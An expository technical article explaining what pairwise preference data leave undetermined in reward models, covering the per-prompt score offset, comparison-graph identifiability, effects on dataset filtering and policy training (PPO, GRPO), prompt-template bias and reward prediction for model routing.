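# What training on comparisons between outputs leaves undetermined about contexts

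## What comparisons within one context can and cannot determine

Preference learning methods train a model on judgments about which of several options is better, instead of on correct answers or numerical grades. In their most familiar use, with language models, a person or another model reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one. A developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which developers use to train a language model or to choose among its answers. The usual reason for comparing instead of grading, given by Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better.

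A *context*, written x, is whatever a model receives before it acts, such as a prompt, an image with a question, or the state of an environment. An *output*, written y, is what someone scores or chooses given the context, such as a response, a caption or an action. A *within-context comparison* is a judgment between two or more outputs for the same context, and most preference data consist only of these comparisons. Raters seldom judge which of two questions an answer fits better, or whether the best answer to one question beats the best answer to another. A trained reward model nevertheless assigns a number to every pair of prompt and response, so people can compare these numbers to get an apparent answer in both cases. Some of these apparent answers have no basis in the data, however much data there is.

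### Scores and the context offset

The standard statistical model is much older than machine learning. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount in their survey. Every competitor has a score, and the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For outputs in a context x, with score s(x,y), the model reads

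P(y₁ preferred to y₂ in x) = σ(s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses either one is one half, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring output's probability to 88 percent. To train a reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(s(x,y⁺) − s(x,y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the output the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected.

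Now add to every score in context x the same number c(x), the *context offset*. Then

[s(x,y₁) + c(x)] − [s(x,y₂) + c(x)] = s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₂).

The offset cancels, so the new scores predict every within-context comparison exactly as well as the old ones. Because c can be any function of the context, the comparisons leave one number undetermined for each prompt. Zhao concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the offset also cancels in every measure of pairwise accuracy and every ranking of the responses to one prompt. A benchmark that checks only whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly therefore cannot detect the offset either.

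The offset cancels in any comparison model where outcomes depend only on score differences, whether or not it uses the logistic curve. Thurstone's older model, which uses the normal distribution instead, is one example, and Fang and colleagues describe a whole class of such models. Better raters or more raters cannot determine the offset either, because adding the same amount to every score in one context leaves the loss unchanged.

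### A table with two questions and two answers

Suppose x₁ is the question "Is 7 prime?" and x₂ is "Is 8 prime?". The two outputs are "Yes" (y₁) and "No" (y₂), and the scores are as follows.

| Context | s(x, "Yes") | s(x, "No") | "Yes" minus "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: Is 7 prime? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂: Is 8 prime? | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| x₂ after adding 5 to its row | 6 | 8 | −2 |

Raters with these scores prefer "Yes" for the first question 88 percent of the time and "No" for the second 88 percent of the time. Adding 5 to the second row changes neither figure, so both tables fit all possible within-context data equally well. But the shift changes how "Yes" compares across the two questions. In the original table, "Yes" scores 2 for the question about 7 and 1 for the question about 8, which is a sensible order. After the shift it scores 2 and 6, so under the reward model, "Yes" appears to be a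 much better answer to "Is 8 prime?" than to "Is 7 prime?".

One relation between the rows survives. The *double difference* is the score difference between two outputs in one context minus the difference between the same two outputs in another:

[s(x₁,y₁) − s(x₁,y₂)] − [s(x₂,y₁) − s(x₂,y₂)] = 2 − (−2) = 4.

Each bracket stays inside one context, so each offset cancels within its own bracket, and the result is 4 before and after the shift.

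The double difference also limits what an offset can do. Let d be the number added to the second row. When d is between −3 and 1, "Yes" scores higher for x₁, the question about 7, and "No" scores higher for x₂, the question about 8. When d is above 1, both answers score higher for the question about 8, and when d is below −3, both score higher for the question about 7. No value of d makes "Yes" score higher for the question about 8 and "No" score higher for the question about 7. Within-context comparisons can therefore rule out a wrong matching of answers to questions, but they cannot determine which question any single answer fits better.

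The direction of people's choices is not enough to determine the size of the double difference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a single binary choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Strength has to be inferred from repeated choices, using an assumed link between strength and error. If raters choose "Yes" 88 percent of the time, the logistic curve converts that frequency into a lead of 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for comparisons between sequences of actions, noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information about the reward than error-free ones, which give only an order. With perfectly consistent raters, the table above would still show that the two questions reverse the ranking, which makes the double difference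 positive, but its size would be unknown. If "Yes" won in both contexts, the order alone would not determine the sign either.

### The comparison graph

Treating the comparisons as a graph makes it easy to count what they leave undetermined. Each context-output pair is a node, and each comparison is an edge between the two nodes that the rater compared. A *connected component* is a set of nodes that are joined to each other by paths of edges and to no other nodes. Fang and colleagues call the scores *identifiable* if unlimited data on the graph's edges would determine them. The scores are identifiable, up to an added constant, exactly when the graph is connected, that is, when it has only one component. This classical result goes back to Ford in 1957 and appears in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021). The constant is undetermined because adding the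 same number to every score changes no difference between scores, so statisticians fix it by a convention such as making the scores sum to zero.

In a graph with several components, the same argument applies to each component separately, so each has its own free constant. Within-context comparisons never join nodes from different contexts, so a dataset with k prompts has at least k components and at least k free constants. A single prompt can contribute more than one component. If raters compare response A with B and response C with D under one prompt, but never A or B with C or D, that prompt contributes two components, and the comparisons don't determine which of the four responses is best.

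If comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt, k − 1 comparisons between prompts can reduce the k constants to one, provided that each joins two previously unconnected components. In the table, one such comparison is enough. Suppose raters are asked whether "Yes" is a better answer to "Is 7 prime?" than to "Is 8 prime?", and their choices follow the same scores. The original table predicts that 73 percent will say it is (a lead of 1), while the shifted table predicts 2 percent (a deficit of 4). Such questions are unusual, but people can answer them.

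Real preference data for language models are far from forming a connected graph. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. In a public arena, language models compete with each other for votes. The data the paper cites cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model in over 26,000 matches on average. In reward modeling, the competitors are prompt-response pairs, and each pair is typically compared with only one other, once. N prompt-response pairs then have N/2 comparisons between them, so the graph has N/2 separate components of two nodes each.

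With so few comparisons, a plain table of scores would be useless even inside a component. Fang and colleagues note that when a competitor defeats every opponent it faces, the likelihood keeps rising with its score, so the estimate diverges to infinity. Every winner is in this position after a single match. Reward models work because they compute scores from features of the text with one shared set of parameters, rather than estimating a table, so the data on one pair inform the score of another.

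### What overlap adds

The offset gap remains because no number of within-context comparisons can determine c(x). A separate gap, the *overlap gap*, is not knowing whether the context changes the ranking of outputs. Within-context comparisons can close this gap, but only if the same outputs appear under more than one context.

The table has *overlap*, since raters compare "Yes" with "No" under both questions. Suppose a score t(y) depends only on the answer. Fitting the first question requires t("Yes") − t("No") = 2, and fitting the second requires −2. With equal amounts of data on each question, the best compromise is a difference of zero, which predicts that raters choose each answer half the time under both questions. Its average loss is 0.69, against 0.37 for the scores in the table, so training strongly disfavors a score that does not depend on the question.

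If the two questions share no outputs, the comparisons no longer require the score to depend on the question. Suppose the second question is "What is the capital of France?", with the answers "Paris" and "Lyon". Every output now occurs under exactly one context, so each output's score can equal its score in that context: t("Yes") = 2, t("No") = 0, t("Paris") = 3, t("Lyon") = 1. This score doesn't depend on the question, yet it reproduces every preference probability exactly. The construction works for any number of prompts as long as no two share an output. A reward model that scored "Paris" above "Lyon" whatever the question would fit these comparisons perfectly, but it would prefer the wrong answer if the question asked for a French city on the Rhône, where Lyon is and Paris is not.

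The same problem arises in statistical models that add measured characteristics to competitors' scores. Fang and colleagues distinguish characteristics that stay with a competitor in every match from those that vary between matches, such as playing at home. The effect of a constant characteristic can't be separated from the competitor's own score without further constraints. This applies to a prompt whose responses appear with no other prompt, because the prompt is a constant characteristic of those responses.

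Comparisons from different contexts can overlap without repeating a pair. Suppose A beats B under one prompt, B beats C under a second, and C beats A under a third. No score that depends only on the output can reproduce this cycle, so context must matter somewhere, but the data do not determine the double difference for any one pair.

The offset gap and the overlap gap are independent, so closing one does not close the other. Overlap adds no edge to the comparison graph, because "Yes" to the question about 7 and "Yes" to the question about 8 are different nodes. Raters could compare the same two answers under a thousand questions and still leave a thousand offsets free. A comparison between "Yes" to "Is 7 prime?" and "Paris" to the question about France would fix the relative level of the two questions, but the score t(y), with suitable values, would still fit every comparison.

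### Where the levels come from

A trained reward model still has an overall reward level for each prompt, even though comparisons between outputs for the same prompt don't determine it. The model's design and training procedure determine whatever the data leave open, and the result may not look arbitrary.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four options that have two features each. An option's score is w₁ times its first feature plus w₂ times its second. People compare (0,0) with (1,1), and (0,1) with (1,0). Nobody compares options across the two pairs, so the comparison graph has two components. The first comparison determines w₁ + w₂ and the second determines w₁ − w₂. Together they determine both weights, and therefore every score difference. This includes the difference between (1,0) and (0,0), which is w₁, even though nobody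 compared those two options. Li and Xu prove a general rank condition for when this happens.

The assumption that scores are linear in the features determines the offset between the groups, which would otherwise require a comparison between them. The data cannot test this assumption, because two free weights can always fit two observed frequencies perfectly. If the true scores are not linear in these features, the inferred offset is wrong and no within-group comparison exposes the error. Adding a third feature that equals 0 throughout the first group and 1 throughout the second makes the offset undetermined again, because the feature cancels from every within-group comparison and its weight is free. A large network has many ways to compute such a feature, for example from the topic or length of the prompt. The weight it ends up with depends on where training started, on any penalty on large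 weights, and on what the network had to learn about the prompt for other reasons. Skalse and colleagues likewise argue that when a reward learned on sequential tasks is moved to an environment whose reachable states are very different from those in training, its values there depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

Measurements on real reward models agree with the view that levels are unconstrained but far from random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so most of the agreement depended on the prompt. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to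 64 percent of the variation in six reward models' scores, but about none of the variation in the human ratings. Three of those six models had trained on numerical ratings, which do constrain the level, so these figures don't isolate the effect of pairwise training. They do show that a reward model's level for a prompt can contain real information about quality along with much that human raters would not recognize.

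### Which decisions the offset can change

Whether ambiguity in a reward is a problem depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which of n answers to that prompt scores highest. It also doesn't affect training a language model to raise its average score on a fixed set of prompts, because the constants change that average by an amount that doesn't depend on the answers. Developers built reward models mainly for these two jobs, which helps explain why leaving each prompt's constant undetermined caused so little trouble.

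Even within one context, there is an exception when a developer combines scores from several reward models. Suppose one model gives two answers the scores 2 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a cautious developer ranks each answer by the lower of its two scores. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes the final ranking match the first model's, while subtracting 10 makes it match the second's. Ranking by the average score isn't affected by such shifts, but ranking by the minimum or median can be. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) identifies this problem and addresses it by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum for each training pair. In the table of prime numbers, this penalty would turn the first row into 1 and −1 and the second into −1 and 1, without worsening the fit. The models in an ensemble then share a convention, but it doesn't establish how answers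 to different questions compare. The best answers to the two questions now tie at 1, whereas in the original table the best answer to the second question led by 1.

Score thresholds fail the test because shifting all the scores for one prompt can change which answers pass. With the original table, a filter that accepts any answer scoring above 2.5 accepts only "No" to "Is 8 prime?". After the shift of 5, it accepts both answers to that question, including the wrong one, and still rejects the correct "Yes" to "Is 7 prime?". In the experiments of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a cutoff that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of six models. The increase may partly reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two datasets differ in where the responses came from and who rated them. A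 developer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the responses improved or the offsets changed. Filtering a pool of answers to many prompts by score has the same weakness, because an offset moves all the answers to a prompt up or down the list together.

The offset matters most directly when an agent can choose its context. If someone picks one of the two questions and answers it as well as possible, the question about 8 is the better choice in the original table, by 3 to 2. Subtracting 5 from that row makes the question about 7 the better choice, by 2 to −2, but doesn't change the best answer to either question. An agent that moves through an environment makes this sort of choice at every step, since its actions determine which state comes next. Adding an arbitrary number to the reward in each state can therefore change what the agent ought to do. *Potential shaping* avoids this by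 changing the reward only by a particular function of the current and next state, which leaves optimal behavior unchanged.

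## Reward models used to choose between answers to different prompts

Developers often use a reward model to filter training data. They collect responses to many prompts, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring share. This ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so the context offset c(x) affects which ones are kept.

In the table of prime numbers, adding 5 to the second row ranks both answers to "Is 8 prime?" above the other two, so a developer who selects the top two of the four answers keeps a wrong one and discards a correct one. Subtracting each row's average is a possible remedy. The average includes the same offset, so the subtraction cancels it, and the two correct answers rank highest again.

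Subtracting a reward model's overall level for each prompt also discards information. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two useless ones, with the same gap in score between the answers in each pair. After the subtraction, the better useless answer scores as high as the better excellent one. The subtraction is therefore less useful the more the model's level for a prompt reflects the real quality of the answers.

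### The Poolwise protocol

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure how well a reward model makes this kind of selection. The protocol uses a pool of responses to many prompts, a score for each response, and a separate measure of quality such as a human rating. It keeps a fixed fraction of the pool with the highest scores, 30 percent in the main analysis, and reports the average quality of the kept set. Random selection gives a baseline, and selecting by the quality measure itself gives an upper bound. The protocol separately reports accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

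The main pool comes from HelpSteer's validation data. It has 378 prompts with four responses each, and the protocol keeps 454 of the 1,512 responses. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. The second pool has 500 news articles from RoSE, a summarization benchmark, with eight summaries each, scored by how much of the key content they cover. The third has 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, with six responses each.

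The study focuses on six reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on numerical ratings.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two small language models to generate twelve extra responses to each HelpSteer prompt. They scored these with the reward model and subtracted the average score from the scores of that prompt's four responses in the pool. This shifts all four scores by the same amount, so the ranking within each prompt doesn't change.

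The kept sets changed a great deal. With the original scores, their average helpfulness was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the upper bound. The subtraction lowered average helpfulness for all six models.

| Reward model | Learned from | Share of kept set replaced | Mean rating of responses added | Mean rating of responses removed | Change in kept set's mean |
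|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two mean ratings, apart from rounding. For the first Skywork model, half the kept set changed, and the new responses averaged 0.66 points lower than those they replaced, which lowered the set's mean rating by 0.33 points. That is about three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection.

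Surprisingly, removing the level of each prompt worsened the selections even for the three models that learned from pairs, whose training objective left that level free. The decline was larger for the two Skywork models than for any model that had learned from ratings. The original levels had moved the selection towards prompts with good answers. When they were removed, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost between 29 and 102 places in the kept set across the six models, while the third with the worst-rated responses gained between 28 and 91.

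Noise in an average of only twelve scores could also damage the selection. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pulled each prompt's average towards the overall average by as much as its noise warranted. The correction was tiny, and the losses still ranged from 0.04 to 0.31 points. The choice of extra responses mattered more. With six responses from a third language model instead of the original twelve, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, and the smallest was no longer clearly different from zero. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the average to subtract on the other half, the chosen fraction was zero in all but one case.

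Results on the other pools were mostly similar. On IFEval, the subtraction lowered the share of selected responses that followed their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On RoSE, it lowered content coverage for five of the six, clearly for four, and barely changed it for ArmoRM. The effect also appeared on HelpSteer when two general-purpose language models acted as judges, with losses of 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

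Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much the selection could still improve. Keeping each prompt's ranking fixed but choosing the best number of answers to keep from each prompt could raise the average rating of the kept sets by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. These are upper bounds, because the calculation uses the ratings themselves, so some of the gain comes from fitting their errors. Even so, they suggest that when a developer keeps 30 percent of such a pool, most of the possible gain is in the comparison between prompts, which pairwise training ignores.

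### Training on each prompt's average rating

A second experiment changed the training instead of the scores. Suppose a reward model gives n responses to one prompt the scores rⱼ, and people gave them the ratings hⱼ. Write eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ for the errors and use a bar for the average over the prompt's responses. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

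Adding an offset to a prompt's scores changes every error and their average by the same amount, so it does not change the first part. The second part compares the prompt's average score with its average rating, and it determines the level of the scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same network. One used both parts, another used both parts but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third used only the first part. All three had the same starting weights, data order and number of updates. The researchers trained them on HelpSteer ratings for 5,239 prompts with four responses each, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and two network sizes.

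| Parameters | Average ratings in training | Accuracy on within-prompt pairs | Mean rating of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | left out | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | left out | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At the larger size, training on the correct averages improved the kept set by 0.118 points over leaving them out (interval 0.072 to 0.160). The improvement appeared in every seed at both sizes. The version without averages was the most accurate on within-prompt pairs, so a developer who chose a 1.7-billion-parameter model by pair accuracy would have chosen the worst of the three for filtering.

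The researchers also trained networks on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, this time including a standard Bradley–Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model's kept set averaged 3.042 on HelpSteer's validation data, against 3.222 for the version with correct averages. When the two chose the best of four responses to one prompt, their results differed by only 0.016 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The missing level explains only part of the 0.180 gap between the kept sets, because the version that left out the averages also had no constraint on its levels, and its kept set averaged 3.162. The remaining 0.120 must come from other differences between the two kinds of training, such as the shape of the loss or the settings that the researchers tuned separately for each.

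### What the levels contain

Comparisons may leave a reward model's zero level arbitrary, as Zhao argues, but the HelpSteer results show that the level a network learns can still be informative. This is plausibly because the network scores all prompts with the same parameters. If it learns from many comparisons that factual errors make an answer worse, it will tend to give low scores to all the answers to a prompt when they all contain factual errors.

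The correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between average scores and average ratings overstate how much the average scores reveal about a prompt, because the models and the raters judged the same responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore compared a model's average score on half of a prompt's responses with the average human rating on the other half. The correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The human averages for the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models' scores captured much of the measurable difference between prompts. For the two Skywork models, selecting with only the prompt-level part of the score produced better sets (3.05 and 3.15) than selecting with only the part left after subtracting it (2.94 and 2.95).

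As on HelpSteer2, the average scores for each prompt also reflect many differences that human raters would not recognize. Differences between prompts accounted for 45 to 65 percent of the variation in HelpSteer scores across 18 reward models and judges, compared with 26 percent for the human ratings. Allowing for rating errors would narrow this gap by raising the human figure to between 32 and 55 percent. Prompt length explains part of the gap. On HelpSteer2, 17 models gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference.

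Ideally a developer would keep the useful part of the level and discard the rest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this by giving the prompt's average and the response's distance from it separate weights, fitted on half the prompts. On the other half, the kept sets changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 points compared with the original scores. Several other adjustments did no better, even though much of the original scores' variation between prompts had no counterpart in the ratings.

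Nobody has yet shown that better selection of this kind leads to a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool once with the original scores and once with the averages subtracted. Only 30 percent of the responses kept by either filter were kept by both. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each set using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model in 50 to 51 percent of comparisons and showed no preference between the two. The test was too insensitive to settle the matter, because training barely improved either model and the judges were inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent.

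The evidence that developers should choose their reward models differently is also weak. Choosing among nine candidates by the quality of the responses they kept, instead of by pair accuracy, gained 0.040 points on new prompts. The gain disappeared when the researchers dropped the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts can't count toward pair accuracy, but they matter for filtering, because a filter should keep all four responses if they are good and none if they are bad.

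### High overall agreement with poor choices within a prompt

The opposite mistake is to credit a scorer for how well its scores track quality across prompts when its job is to pick the best answer to a single prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this mistake on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Each prompt had four candidate responses with reference quality labels. An August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100.

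Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. But using the judge to choose among the four responses to each prompt achieved only 21.0 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. The judge picked the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent by guessing.

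Differences between prompts explain the discrepancy. They accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variation in the labels. Within prompts, scores and labels correlated at only 0.27. When each kind of agreement is weighted by its share of the variation, agreement within prompts contributes about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from the judge and the labels agreeing on which prompts had better answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt.

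The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67 percent of the time. Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs, showed the judge both responses in each, and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. About 500 of these pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which makes the figures better than they would be on ordinary pairs. The gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates and a limit on the number of comparisons.

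The correlation of 0.47 across all responses is relevant to filtering a dataset, while pair accuracy is relevant to picking the best of several answers, so neither can substitute for the other.

### Training a language model with an offset reward

Reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a language model to earn high rewards. The best possible outcome of that training does not depend on the offset, so filtering could be seen as a side issue.

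The claim about the best outcome is correct and easy to prove. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their survey, the usual aim is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a single prompt x, with π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = Σᵧ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

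Here π_ref is the reference model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the probabilities sum to one, adding c(x) to every reward raises the first term by c(x) for every π and does not change the penalty, so the same language model remains the best.

The formula for the optimum shows the same cancellation:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σᵧ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

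The *partition function* Z(x) makes the probabilities add to one. Solving the formula for r(x,y) and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. For "Is 8 prime?", with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the optimal model answers "No" 88 percent of the time before and after adding 5 to every reward in the row.

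This proof applies only to the optimum of training. Actual training takes many small steps based on sampled responses, and adding an offset δ(x) to the rewards for a prompt x can change those steps. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* for proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds V(x), a second network's prediction of the average reward for the prompt, and less likely if its reward falls below V(x). The offset would leave the updates unchanged if V(x) also rose by δ(x). But V(x) starts from the same values whichever reward the developer uses, so the updates differ until V(x) has adjusted.

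For the question about 8, suppose the language model gives each answer half the time, V(x) is zero, and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of answering "No". Answering "No", which has a reward of 3, gives an update of 3 × ½ = 1.5. Answering "Yes", which has a reward of 1, gives an update of −½. The average update is 0.5, which is in the right direction. Adding 5 to both rewards changes the two updates to 4 and −3. Their average is still 0.5, but individual updates vary far more. If V(x) equals the true average reward, which is 2 before the shift and 7 after it, both answers give an update of 0.5.

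Raising the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the average update, because the responses' probabilities always sum to one. However, full PPO also limits how far it can change a response's probability in one round, and that limit depends on whether the reward is above or below V(x). An offset can move a reward from one side of V(x) to the other, so in full PPO even the average update can change.

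Wu and colleagues proposed an alternative called P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so the offset cancels at every step. In their tests, the language model GPT-4 chose P3O's answers over PPO's in 57 percent of comparisons on a dataset of questions to an assistant. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because P3O also omits the second network and updates whole responses instead of individual tokens.

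Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which later became widely used, extends the idea to more responses. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The prompt's offset is the same in each reward and in the average, so the subtraction cancels it exactly in every update, and it doesn't affect the standard deviation. Subtracting an average taken over a batch of different prompts would not cancel the offsets, because each prompt has its own.

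GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the responses to a prompt from each response's reward, the same kind of subtraction that lowered the quality of filtering on HelpSteer. This removes nothing useful in policy training, because the developer has already chosen the prompts and the algorithm only has to learn which responses to each prompt are better.

### Biases tied to the format of the answer

The offset cancels only if it is the same for every response to a prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models often learn offsets that don't meet this condition. A reward model reads the prompt and response as one text, so it can attach a bias to the combination of a prompt and the usual format of its answers, which they call *prompt-template bias*.

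Suppose raters compare only essays when a prompt asks for an essay, and only advertisements when it asks for an advertisement. Their choices don't determine how much the reward model favors one format over the other. This does no harm until the language model, during its own training, answers a request for an advertisement with something like an essay. The undetermined preference then affects how that answer ranks against an advertisement written for the same prompt. Subtracting the average reward of the group of answers to that prompt can't remove the preference, because it raises the reward of only some of them.

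Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a passage in the style of a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, so the response in the wrong format scored slightly higher.

Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model. At the prompt's last token, this output predicts C, the average score for the prompt. Training penalizes the squared difference between each of the two responses' scores and C, and the developer subtracts C from the rewards when training the language model. A reward model with this addition correctly scored the advertisement (−4.19) above the article (−5.76).

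Wang and colleagues report that their method improves on ordinary training, but their derivation explains the source of the bias better than it explains how the method removes it. The model computes C before it reads the response, so subtracting C cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. The improvement in the example must come from the penalty's effect on how the scores were trained. If C can adapt freely to each prompt, it will settle halfway between the two scores, and the penalty becomes half the squared gap between them. This discourages large gaps but favors neither format, and it leaves the overall level of the scores as undetermined as before.

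The derivation also assumes that different kinds of prompts would have similar average rewards without the bias. Training a language model doesn't depend on this assumption, but filtering a dataset would, and the average quality of answers in HelpSteer did differ between prompts.

### Predicting the reward before seeing the answer

A company with several language models may want to send each prompt to the one that will answer it best, or to a cheaper one that will do almost as well. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tried to make this choice by predicting the average reward that each model's answers to a prompt would receive. They point out that this might have been impossible even in principle, because the average reward includes the prompt's offset, and if the offsets were truly random, nothing in the prompt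 would predict them.

The experiment used 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, five language models, and three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry model. Each language model answered every prompt 32 times, and each reward model's scores for those answers were averaged. A linear formula predicted this average from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that another network computes from the text. On new prompts, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in average scores for the first reward model, 29 to 45 percent for the second, and 22 to 44 percent for the third. Part of this predictability reflects differences between the four kinds of prompt. Among the mathematics prompts alone, the second reward model's averages were nearly unpredictable for four of the five language models.

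Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. Reward models see many prompts with only a few responses each, so scoring all prompts on one scale may be the easiest way to generalize. Some responses, such as refusals, may also score low on every prompt, which would give the prompts a common reference point. Comparisons don't force a reward model to score refusals equally across prompts, but it might do so anyway because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

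The levels can be predictable without being meaningful. If a reward model lowered all its scores in proportion to the length of the prompt, its levels would be easy to predict but would not measure the quality of the answers.

The predictions did identify the better of two language models about as well as classifiers trained directly on which model had won. With the cost of each model taken into account, choosing models by these predictions gave better results than always using one model or choosing at random. This success is not evidence about the offset, because the choice is always between models answering the same prompt. Any offset adds the same amount to every model's expected reward and cancels. It would not cancel if the company used the predicted rewards to decide which prompts to pass on to a human expert, because the company would again be comparing rewards across prompts.

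## Reward models that barely use the prompt

The overall level of a prompt's scores matters only when someone compares answers to different prompts. But a reward model whose scores depend too little on the prompt can also rank the answers to a single prompt badly. The overlap gap makes this possible because, if raters never judge the same responses under two prompts, a score that depends only on the response can reproduce all their choices.

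With two questions, such a score could be a list of answers. A network that learns from thousands of pairs needs a more general property of responses that predicts which one raters choose. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting words if the longer response wins 80 percent of the time. Fluency, formatting and internal consistency can also predict choices. Some of these properties are real merits, so a reward model that measured only these properties could still do well on ordinary tests. It would fail when two responses are equally well written and only the prompt determines which is better.

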